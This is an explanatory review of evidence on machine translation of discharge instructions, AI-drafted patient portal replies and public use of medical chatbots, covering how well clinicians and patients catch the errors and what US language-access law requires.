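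Another option is to check what the reader has understood. *Ouvia* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with spoken English requests about health care or everyday matters, such as booking a taxi, which four systems translated into Portuguese. Native Portuguese speakers read a translation and answered up to ten questions about it, and a bilingual person marked their answers. The 174 English speakers who had recorded the requests rated how usable the translations were, first without help and then after seeing the Portuguese reader's results and the bilingual person's score for the translation.

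After senders saw how many questions the reader got right, their ratings fell by about 0.2 points out of 5 among Americans and by 0.4 among native Hindi speakers, whose translations tended to be worse. The ratings also became more spread out, which suggests that the results helped senders tell good translations from bad ones. In the end, senders rated only about half of the exchanges as usable. Attanasio and colleagues found that the reader's answers predicted these ratings much better than standard automatic quality scores did, partly because senders had just seen the reader's results but not the automatic scores.

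This check tests how the reader understood the words, so it can catch errors that a backtranslation hides, such as the Spanish sentence about putting clothes on a wound. But readers cannot do it alone. A patient who has read "two tablets once a day" will confidently answer "two", and only someone who knows the original instruction can tell her that she is wrong. A bilingual person did this in the experiment. Without one, the physician has to understand the patient's answer, which is easiest if the patient can write a number, point to a date or count out the tablets.

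## How can clinicians judge a machine translation meant for a patient?

Clinicians were using machine translation with patients before researchers had tested any aids for them. To find out how clinicians manage, Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi interviewed 20 physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives in the United States for *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (2022). Fifteen worked in family medicine or in obstetrics and gynaecology, and the researchers recruited participants through referrals from earlier ones. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what clinicians do, but not of how often they do it.

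### When clinicians skip the interpreter

The clinicians preferred professional interpreters, especially when a patient had to consent to treatment, but reaching one took time. A nephrologist said that a call was not worth it for one or two short questions. A family physician said that on early-morning rounds with patients who spoke rarer languages, the team would wait on hold for 15 minutes and then use Google Translate. An interpreter could also double the length of a visit, and some patients didn't want one. A Russian-speaking woman who learned during pregnancy that she had HIV wanted nobody else to know, so her physician could not explain the antiretroviral drugs during the birth.

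Nineteen of the 20 clinicians had used Google Translate when they already knew some of the patient's language, mainly to check particular words. This is fairly safe, because they can compare the output with what they know. They generally used it as a last resort when they did not know the language, and only for simple questions, such as whether the patient was in pain or felt sick. The patient's reply or expression usually shows at once whether such a question made sense, but a physician gets no such signal from a discharge sheet.

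Both legal and clinical risk influenced these choices. The nephrologist expected nobody to support a doctor who had relied on Google Translate for a patient's consent. The clinicians considered taking a patient's history low-stakes, partly because it carries less liability than consent to surgery. But a history includes allergies and current medicines, and a mistranslated answer about either could lead to a dangerous prescription.

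### Why a patient's "yes" proves little

Many clinicians had met patients who told the doctor they understood the plan and then expressed doubts to a nurse. The interviewees thought that some patients found a physician's authority intimidating, some did not want to take up the doctor's time, and some did not know how to express their concerns in English. English-speaking patients did the same, but less often. Mehandru and colleagues also cite research showing that people with limited health literacy or complicated discharge plans may overestimate how much they have understood.

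Suppose a physician asks 100 patients whether they understand their instructions. All 80 who understand say "yes", but so do 15 of the 20 who have misunderstood. Of the 95 patients who say "yes", 80 (84%) have understood. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that a patient has understood only slightly, from 80% to 84%.

Teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words, is more informative than asking whether they understand, because someone who has misunderstood will find it hard to give the right answer. Suppose 80 of 100 patients understand the plan. If 76 of them explain it correctly, and only two of the other 20 do so by luck, then 76 of the 78 correct explanations (97%) come from patients who understood. These numbers are invented, but the advantage of teach-back does not depend on them. An orthopaedic surgeon in the interviews ended each visit by asking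 patients whether they understood, then tested whether they did by asking them to explain what they had discussed.

One physician who could find no Marshallese interpreter did teach-back by miming and drawing the instructions and having her patients mime or draw them back. This works better for instructions about a dose or a bandage than for a list of warning symptoms. Machine translation of a patient's spoken reply allows more detail, but it can introduce a new error or happen to cancel out one in the original translation, which hides it from the clinician.

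Even a clearly wrong answer from the patient does not show what caused the misunderstanding. The clinicians had trouble telling a mistranslation from a patient's unfamiliarity with the medical ideas. If the translation is wrong, the physician needs to reword the English or find a translator, but even a perfect translation of the same sentence will not help a patient who has never heard of the condition. If there is a written sheet, the patient also has to read it and explain it before going home, because teach-back after a conversation shows only that the patient understood the conversation.

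Clinicians also worried about the quality of human interpreters and used similar checks on them. An obstetrician asked the interpreter every two or three sentences to say in English what the patient had just heard. Another clinician watched for reactions that did not fit, such as a patient staying calm after bad news, and grew suspicious when an interpreter took two minutes to convey a short sentence. Reactions and length are weaker evidence than teach-back, because people react to bad news in different ways and an interpreter may need several sentences to explain a term that has no equivalent.

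### How often translated discharge instructions are wrong

A physician who can't check a translation can at least find out how well the system has done in the patient's language. The best-known early figures come from a 2019 evaluation by Khoong and colleagues, in which Google Translate accurately translated 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese sentences in emergency department discharge instructions. According to Mehandru and colleagues, the errors risked clinically significant harm in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Google has since changed its system, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have found the same gap between languages.

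*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. An error counted as clinically impactful if the translators expected it to harm the patient or to impair or delay care. In one such error, a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". In another, a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a test tube.

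The table shows how many sections, and how many complete sets of instructions, contained at least one clinically impactful error:

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Complete sets, machine | Complete sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

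The figures for complete sets matter more to patients than the figures for sections, because patients take home the whole sheet. In Spanish, the machine and the professionals did equally well by section, but eight of the machine's 34 complete sets contained an impactful error, compared with four of the professionals'. That difference could easily be due to chance, but 34 sets may also be too few to detect a real difference.

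The Seattle study scored whole sections, which have more chances to include an error than single sentences do, and its threshold included errors that would only delay care. Its Chinese figure of 52% therefore does not mean that machine translation has become six times worse since 2019. The professional translations are a better comparison because the same people scored them by the same rules. The share of sections with an impactful error was higher for machine translation than for professional translation, by 32 percentage points in Chinese and 79 points in Somali. The professional translations were also far from error-free, at least as judged by other translators.

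The tool was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system built only for translation. The hospital had also considered a large language model from Microsoft, but its language staff preferred the translation system after trying both on two sets of instructions per language, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model might invent content. The study therefore provides little evidence about language models. The hospital also tried training the system further on its own translated leaflets. Staff judged that this helped only in Vietnamese, although the hospital used 1,917 documents for Spanish and only 433 for Vietnamese. Microsoft did not offer the extra training for Somali, where the system most needed improvement.

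The machine translations were also less fluent than the professional ones in all four languages. In Somali they averaged 2.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the professionals. A Somali-speaking parent would probably have noticed a problem that a physician who knew no Somali would miss. In Chinese the machine translations averaged 3.0, so a reader might also have had some warning, though not necessarily at the sentence with the dangerous error.

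A professional translation is often not available when the patient leaves. Martos and colleagues write that hospitals can sometimes get one within two hours but more commonly wait several days. In many hospitals, the alternative to a machine translation is a sheet of instructions in English. A later study of emergency departments cites research in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their discharge instructions in that language. English instructions can also harm these patients, but the error rates in the table don't measure that harm.

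### Language models in the emergency department

That later study, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate as they were in September 2024. An emergency physician wrote four short sets of instructions, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. Each tool translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and a hospital translator for each language scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

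Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful content in two of the four Albanian translations and one of the four Portuguese ones. The problems were mistranslated abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis. The translators found nothing potentially harmful in ChatGPT-4's translations. Average quality scores were close, at 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. Only the gap between ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Albanian was clearly more than chance.

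ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful content, but it was tested on only 12 translations. A tool that produces harmful content in 22% of translations would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 12, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in five. The Vietnamese results show how much the findings depend on the material and the scorers. None of the three tools produced a potentially harmful Vietnamese translation in this study, but 41% of the Vietnamese sections in Seattle had a clinically impactful error.

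There is more evidence for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to translate 100 randomly chosen instructions that doctors at a Boston hospital had typed for real patients. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters scored the translations, and any score of 3 or less out of 5 triggered a review. This happened once, because a reviewer objected to "conmoción cerebral" as a translation of "concussion". On review, the team accepted it as one of several correct terms.

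By the same reasoning, finding no unacceptable translations in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This is much stronger evidence than 12 clean translations, but it comes from one language and one hospital. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the model on other discharge notes from the same period, so a physician who pastes a note into a chatbot might get worse results. They did not have professionals translate the same notes, so we can't tell whether the model did better or worse than a person would have.

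Both studies used 2024 models, and newer ones may make fewer errors. Neither study included Chinese, so the results are of little help to the physician with the Chinese sheet. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals test each language and type of document themselves and start with those that a system handles well, such as routine discharge summaries in Spanish.

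### Two aids for 65 physicians

Error rates can guide the choice of system, but the physician also has to decide about each sentence. Mehandru and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the source of the "clonazepam bridge" example, tested whether quality estimation or backtranslation helps with that decision. They randomly assigned 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to quality estimation (30) or backtranslation (35). The experiment used 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the Chinese translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated the clinical risk of each.

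Every participant first decided, without help, whether to give each translation to a patient. They then judged the same sentences again with their assigned aid. The backtranslation group saw Google's translation of the Chinese back into English. The other group saw one of three labels from a system called COMET-QE, which rated the translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. The system's adequacy ratings agreed with the bilingual physicians' 66% of the time.

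The researchers asked participants to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations. This probably made participants more willing to give a patient a doubtful sentence than they would be in a real emergency department.

The confidence-weighted accuracy scores below appear to be the result of the usual formula multiplied by 100, so that 100 would mean always right and always certain:

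| Aid | Score without aid | Score with aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | 11.2 | 19.6 | +8.4 |
| Backtranslation | 7.9 | 8.6 | +0.7 |

Of the two aids, only quality estimation produced a statistically significant gain. All four scores are low. A clinician who handed over every translated sentence with full confidence would have scored 7.1, and the backtranslation group scored little higher than that, with or without the aid.

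The quality estimation group may have improved mainly by following the labels. A physician who followed a tool that was right 66% of the time, always with a confidence of 3, would score 0.6 × (0.66 − 0.34) × 100, or about 19, which is almost exactly the group's average. This doesn't prove that the physicians simply followed the tool, since other combinations of accuracy and confidence give the same score. But physicians who rely on the labels will also miss whatever the tool misses. Of the nine translations with moderate or greater clinical risk, the tool labelled two as fully consistent with the source.

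The results for individual sentences favoured backtranslation. The researchers published results for a selection of sentences, including these six with moderate or greater clinical risk:

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Right decisions with backtranslation | Right decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and "clonazepam bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
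| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller, alcohol and driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

Nearly all the physicians who had a backtranslation of the antibiotic sentence withheld the Chinese translation, while almost half of those who had a quality label would have given it to the patient. Across the six sentences, the averages were 87% and 46%. TRAILS, a research institute to which some of the researchers belong, says in *Evaluating Machine Translation Systems in Emergency Rooms* that backtranslation did not improve judgements on average but did help physicians identify critical errors.

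### Better judgement or more caution?

Backtranslation improved the physicians' judgement only if it widened the gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad translations. The overall score suggests that they also withheld many good translations.

A rough calculation shows why. If the physicians always stated a confidence of 4, a score of 8.6 corresponds to about 15.5 right decisions out of 28. If they rightly withheld 80% of the 13 inadequate translations, that accounts for 10.4 of the right decisions. The other 5.1 would be adequate translations they accepted, about a third of the 15.

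The same can be done for their decisions without the aid. A score of 7.9 at the same confidence means about 15.4 right decisions. If they had accepted 60% of the adequate translations at that stage, they would have withheld about half of the inadequate ones. The two stages would then compare as follows:

| | Adequate translations accepted | Inadequate translations accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
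| Without aid | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| With backtranslation | 34% | 20% | 14 points |

In this example, backtranslation makes the physicians slightly better at telling good translations from bad ones and much more cautious. The 60%, the 80% and the constant confidence are assumptions, but other reasonable values also leave the gap small. The conclusion would change if the physicians' confidence had shifted greatly between the two stages or differed greatly between right and wrong decisions. Separate results for the two kinds of translation also support the conclusion, because the backtranslation group scored higher than the other group on the inadequate translations and lower on the adequate ones.

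Their distrust may have come from the backtranslations. A good Chinese translation can produce an awkward English backtranslation, and a physician who sees several of these may start to doubt all the translations. Afterwards, the backtranslation group rated their confidence in using Google Translate in clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, while the other group rated the quality estimation tool at 2.6.

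Backtranslation does not always have this effect. In Ki and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 guidance, people who saw a backtranslation accepted most of the safe translations and held back most of the unsafe ones. Apart from the inserted errors, those Spanish texts were good human translations and probably came back as smooth English, whereas the physicians had Google's machine translations into Chinese.

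It is also unclear how much of the difference on dangerous sentences came from backtranslation. The figures for individual sentences compare the two aids with each other, not with physicians' unaided decisions. If, for example, 70% of physicians would have withheld the antibiotic sentence unaided, then backtranslation raised that share by 24 points and quality estimation lowered it by 17. A reassuring label on a dangerous translation could well lower it. The experiment therefore provides evidence that backtranslation is safer than this kind of quality label for serious errors, but weaker evidence that it is safer than no aid.

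The unaided decisions always came first and concerned the same sentences, so any improvement could partly reflect a second look at the English. A third group that judged the sentences twice without an aid would have settled this. The backtranslation group also had a second look and its score barely moved, which is some evidence against this explanation. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two aids fairer, although the quality estimation group started 3.3 points ahead.

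Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids but did not test this. When asked what they would want instead, the physicians mostly chose a plain indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where any errors were, and medical categories of error. The first would be convenient but would have the same weakness as the labels. If it were wrong about an antibiotic dose, the physician would have no way to tell.

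### What US law requires

For a discharge sheet in a US hospital, federal law already limits the physician's choice. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and its regulations cover patients with limited English. The government's online copy of the regulations, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, permits machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review it in any of three situations:

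- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions with a diagnosis and drug doses would normally meet at least one of these conditions. National Law Review's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* points out that many other health-care documents would too. Even a good backtranslation or quality score does not meet the requirement, because neither is a review by a qualified translator. A quick look from a colleague who speaks Chinese does not meet it either. The regulations define a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can translate accurately and impartially with any specialised vocabulary, and follows the profession's ethical principles.

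The copy of the regulations cited here, last updated on 20 July 2026, still contains the requirement. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same set of rules in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remained in force. HHS has since changed how it enforces Title VI, a separate civil rights law. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that removes disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, as a test of discrimination under that law. Hospitals should check the current text of both the translation requirement and the Title VI rules.

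*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a non-binding letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, explains how the office understood the requirement in December 2024. In an emergency, such as when a paramedic has no other way to talk to a patient, it may be reasonable to use machine translation immediately and have a translator check it as soon as practicable. For documents that don't require review, the letter advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors, but a warning does not replace review where the rule requires it.

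The physician in the emergency department may therefore face a patient who is ready to leave and a translator who can't review the sheet until tomorrow. The regulations also require hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one, so the physician can have an interpreter go through the English instructions aloud and use teach-back to check that the patient understands the doses and warning signs. The hospital can send the Chinese sheet once a translator has reviewed it. The patient will have nothing in Chinese to consult that night, which matters because people forget much of what they hear at discharge.

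### Whether human review works

Human review works only if the reviewer pays attention. Lopez and colleagues warn that translators, like other users, may come to rely on a machine's draft and stop evaluating it properly. They suggest that the software occasionally ask a translator to justify leaving a sentence unchanged, much as hospital record systems ask doctors to justify overriding a warning about drug interactions. They do not report testing this idea, and staff who see such prompts too often might learn to dismiss them.

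Reviewers can read both languages, so they can find errors that the physician cannot. Their work is easier if the original English is clear. The clinicians in Mehandru and colleagues' interviews had learned to avoid jargon with both interpreters and software. Lopez and colleagues suggest having a language model tidy up the physician's notes before translating them. That adds another output to check, but the physician can check it herself because it is in English.

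How much time a draft saves depends on its quality. A reviewer of the Seattle translations would have found a clinically impactful error in about one in 14 sections in Spanish and more than nine in ten in Somali. Translating the instructions into Somali from scratch might have been quicker than correcting the draft.

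## How well do clinicians and patients catch errors in AI-written messages and health advice?

Many people who use AI in health care can read the whole output, unlike the physician with the Chinese sheet. For example, a doctor might check an AI-drafted reply to a patient, or a patient might ask a chatbot in her own language whether a headache needs a hospital visit. They still have to notice when something is wrong or missing.

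### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Patients in the United States often write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website that also holds their medical records. Some hospitals have a language model draft the reply, which the doctor can edit or send unchanged. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

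- one had a typo in the name of a medicine;
- one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must have edited each draft but left the error in, so editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean that the physician checked it for errors.

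In a survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 said the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one error, at least 14 of those 15 had done so. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they might be even less watchful in ordinary work, where errors are probably rarer than four in 18 drafts.

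This simulation was small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study also can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

Good writing may make a draft seem more reliable than it is, much as fluency does in a translation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a comparison of ten replies by GPT-3.5 with ten by doctors. Health professionals rated the AI's replies more empathetic and more readable but found no significant difference in accuracy. With so few replies, only a large difference would have shown up.

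AI advice can still help doctors on average. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 pairs of decisions by 46 physicians whose work included skin conditions. The researchers had not told them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to accept some of its wrong answers.

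### Drafts in everyday use

Doctors seem more cautious with drafts in everyday work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Some thought the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes a five-week pilot in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts. They replied no faster, although their task-load score fell from 61 to 47.

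These pilots don't show how many errors reached patients. Researchers commonly measured reply length and how much text clinicians changed, but the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study often changed text without removing the error. To count the errors patients received, someone would have to check a sample of sent messages against the patients' records.

Studies of AI-drafted visit notes have a similar gap. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised names, doses and details of tests, but their edits don't show which errors they missed. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes may be easier to check because the reviewer can compare them with what someone said. A doctor checking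 a drafted reply about a child's stomach bug has to think of possibilities the draft omits, such as ketoacidosis.

According to the same review, omissions are especially hard to spot. That may help explain why the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed the errors in the two drafts that failed to flag an emergency. But they missed the misspelt medicine and the outdated vaccine advice about as often, so the difficulty of spotting omissions can't be the whole explanation.

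Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a 2026 Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real portal conversations between doctors and more than 10,000 patients. The researchers measured how closely AI drafts matched what physicians would write. The drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Because the drafts weren't tested in live use, the analysis shows what doctors would have to correct but not whether they would correct it.

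### Asking a chatbot what is wrong

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice have no doctor checking the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom managed without that check. Each participant imagined being the patient in a written scenario, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

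The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 answers, with no more than two from any participant.

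The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' performance alone with what they mentioned in conversation with participants:

| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition named, alone | Relevant condition named, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

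Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If model users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

The result for conditions is clear, but the study could have missed a small effect on people's actions. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about six percentage points. Following the models exactly would not have solved the problem either, because the models' own choice of action was right only 56.3% of the time on average. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

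The GPT-4o users did no better than the control group, yet they were significantly more willing to recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. Someone who never learns the correct diagnosis has little reason to doubt a clear, sympathetic answer.

### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they saw the whole scenario but only 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any symptoms. One participant asking about gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

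The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

The larger drop came between the conversations and the participants' final answers. A relevant condition appeared in 69% of the conversations but in less than 35% of the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

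A rough calculation shows how much each loss mattered. Suppose that participants took all their relevant conditions from the conversation. Let m be the share of conversations in which the model names one, and s the share of those in which the participant includes it in the final answer. The share of right answers is then

ms.

The models mentioned a relevant condition 69% of the time, but participants named one at most 34.5% of the time, so they kept at most half of the relevant conditions mentioned. If participants had told the models everything, the models might have mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time. But if participants had still kept the same share, they would have named one less than 48% of the time, roughly the same as the control group. If they had instead kept every relevant condition that the models did mention, they would have named one 69% of the time.

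The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and the participants, because an answer counted as right if any condition it named was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants mostly named only one or two conditions. However, the control group was scored the same way and still did better than the chatbot users.

### Knowledge and time

A doctor and a patient can miss the same error for different reasons. The doctor probably knows the signs of ketoacidosis, but she has many messages to answer and the draft in front of her looks plausible. Deciding on the main advice before opening the draft might help her, but forming an opinion first would do little for a patient who doesn't know which conditions are dangerous.

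Patients also don't know which details matter. Two of Bean and colleagues' participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues point out that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding that a doctor would have asked about. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, instead contrasts the first person's "terrible" headache with the second's "worst headache ever".

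Some participants did correct the model. One steered it back after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and another withheld a symptom to test its suggestions. Outside experiments, few people seem to check. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had checked the information elsewhere and 30 had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, so people seemed more cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice but less inclined to verify it.

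A chatbot could make up for some of the patient's missing knowledge by asking questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built at Google that asks for relevant details before it answers. In a randomised comparison, participants rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, but these ratings don't measure whether they made better decisions. Good questions might also reduce the second loss if they let the model rule out some conditions and give the patient a shorter list to choose from.

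### Have newer models done better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now old. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, current models are significantly better at health questions and the company has retired the one in the study. The spokesperson cited internal data, which outsiders can't check.

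Independent tests of newer models have mostly left out the public. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* found that ChatGPT answered 53 of 61 questions with full accuracy in 2024 and 57 in 2026. The improvement was not statistically significant, and the other four answers in 2026 were still misleading. Tests that use ready-made questions also don't measure how well people decide what to tell the model.

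Even tests without patients can give different results depending on their format. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's health product 60 written cases and compared its advice with doctors' judgements. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of the emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the model to pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in an exam format and with messages written as a patient might write them, and blamed the exam format for the failures. Messages in a patient's style are more realistic, but they don't show what a patient does with the reply.

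Other researchers use a language model to play the patient. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to run both a triage tool and the simulated patients who consulted it. Bean and colleagues had earlier tested simulated patients on their own scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and different scenarios were easy for the two groups. Good results with simulated patients are therefore weak evidence that a tool will work for the public.

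No published study appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with newer models and members of the public. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the team planned to run similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

### What a fair retest would need

A fair retest would again randomly assign members of the public and score their final decisions. It should report underestimates and overestimates of urgency separately, because staying at home with a brain haemorrhage is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. It should also test the chatbots through the companies' own apps, because Bean and colleagues used their own interface, which may have behaved differently.

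The scenarios would have to be new. Bean and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch so that the models could not have seen them in training, but they have since published them online. New scenarios might be easier or harder, so the results would be hard to compare with the old ones. Testing Llama 3 again, which anyone can still run, would help. If its users did about as well as in 2024, better results with a newer model would more likely reflect the model than the scenarios.

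In 2024, few search results came with an AI-written summary, but a control group searching the web today would probably see many. The retest would therefore partly compare one AI system with another. That is still the right comparison for someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, but testing whether AI advice helps at all would require another group that used only sources such as the National Health Service website.

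Written scenarios also give participants a complete description of the problem, which real patients have to produce themselves. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests should start earlier, with the vague or mistaken concerns that patients bring, and check whether the model asks key questions and corrects unsafe plans. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA Lifestyle that people may also talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Bean and colleagues recommend more realistic tests once models succeed with scenarios. A study of people with real symptoms would need a clinician to assess each participant promptly, to determine what they should have done and to step in if the chatbot had told someone with an emergency to stay at home.

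## How should error rates, stakes and checks be combined into a decision?

A physician's decision about whether to rely on a system's output depends on the system's error rate, how much harm an error would do, how hard it is to reach a person, and how well she can check the output first.

### The cost of each choice

Let p be the chance that an output contains a harmful error, and L the cost of that error. Let H be the cost of going to a person instead, such as an interpreter or translator, including the wait. Let k be the cost of a check that either gives a warning or doesn't. A user who checks goes to a person after a warning and otherwise relies on the output. The average costs are:

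| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Rely on the output | pL |
| Go to a person | H |
| Check first | k + P(warning) × H + P(missed error) × L |

P(missed error) is the chance that the output contains a harmful error and the check gives no warning. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. Losses can be measured in any unit, since only the ratios between them matter. These formulas assume that the person makes no mistakes.

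### An example with 28 translations

The experiment by Mehandru and colleagues with 65 physicians provides figures for a real check. Bilingual physicians rated 9 of the 28 Chinese translations as a moderate or greater clinical risk, which counts as harmful here. The quality estimation tool labelled the translations as follows:

| Label | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 2 | 12 |
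| Keeps most of the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps only some of the meaning | 2 | 2 |

Half of the translations given the middle label were harmful, the same share as for the worst label. It therefore makes sense to treat both labels as warnings, even though the middle one sounds reassuring. Together, they were given to 7 of the 9 harmful translations (78%) and 7 of the 19 others (37%).

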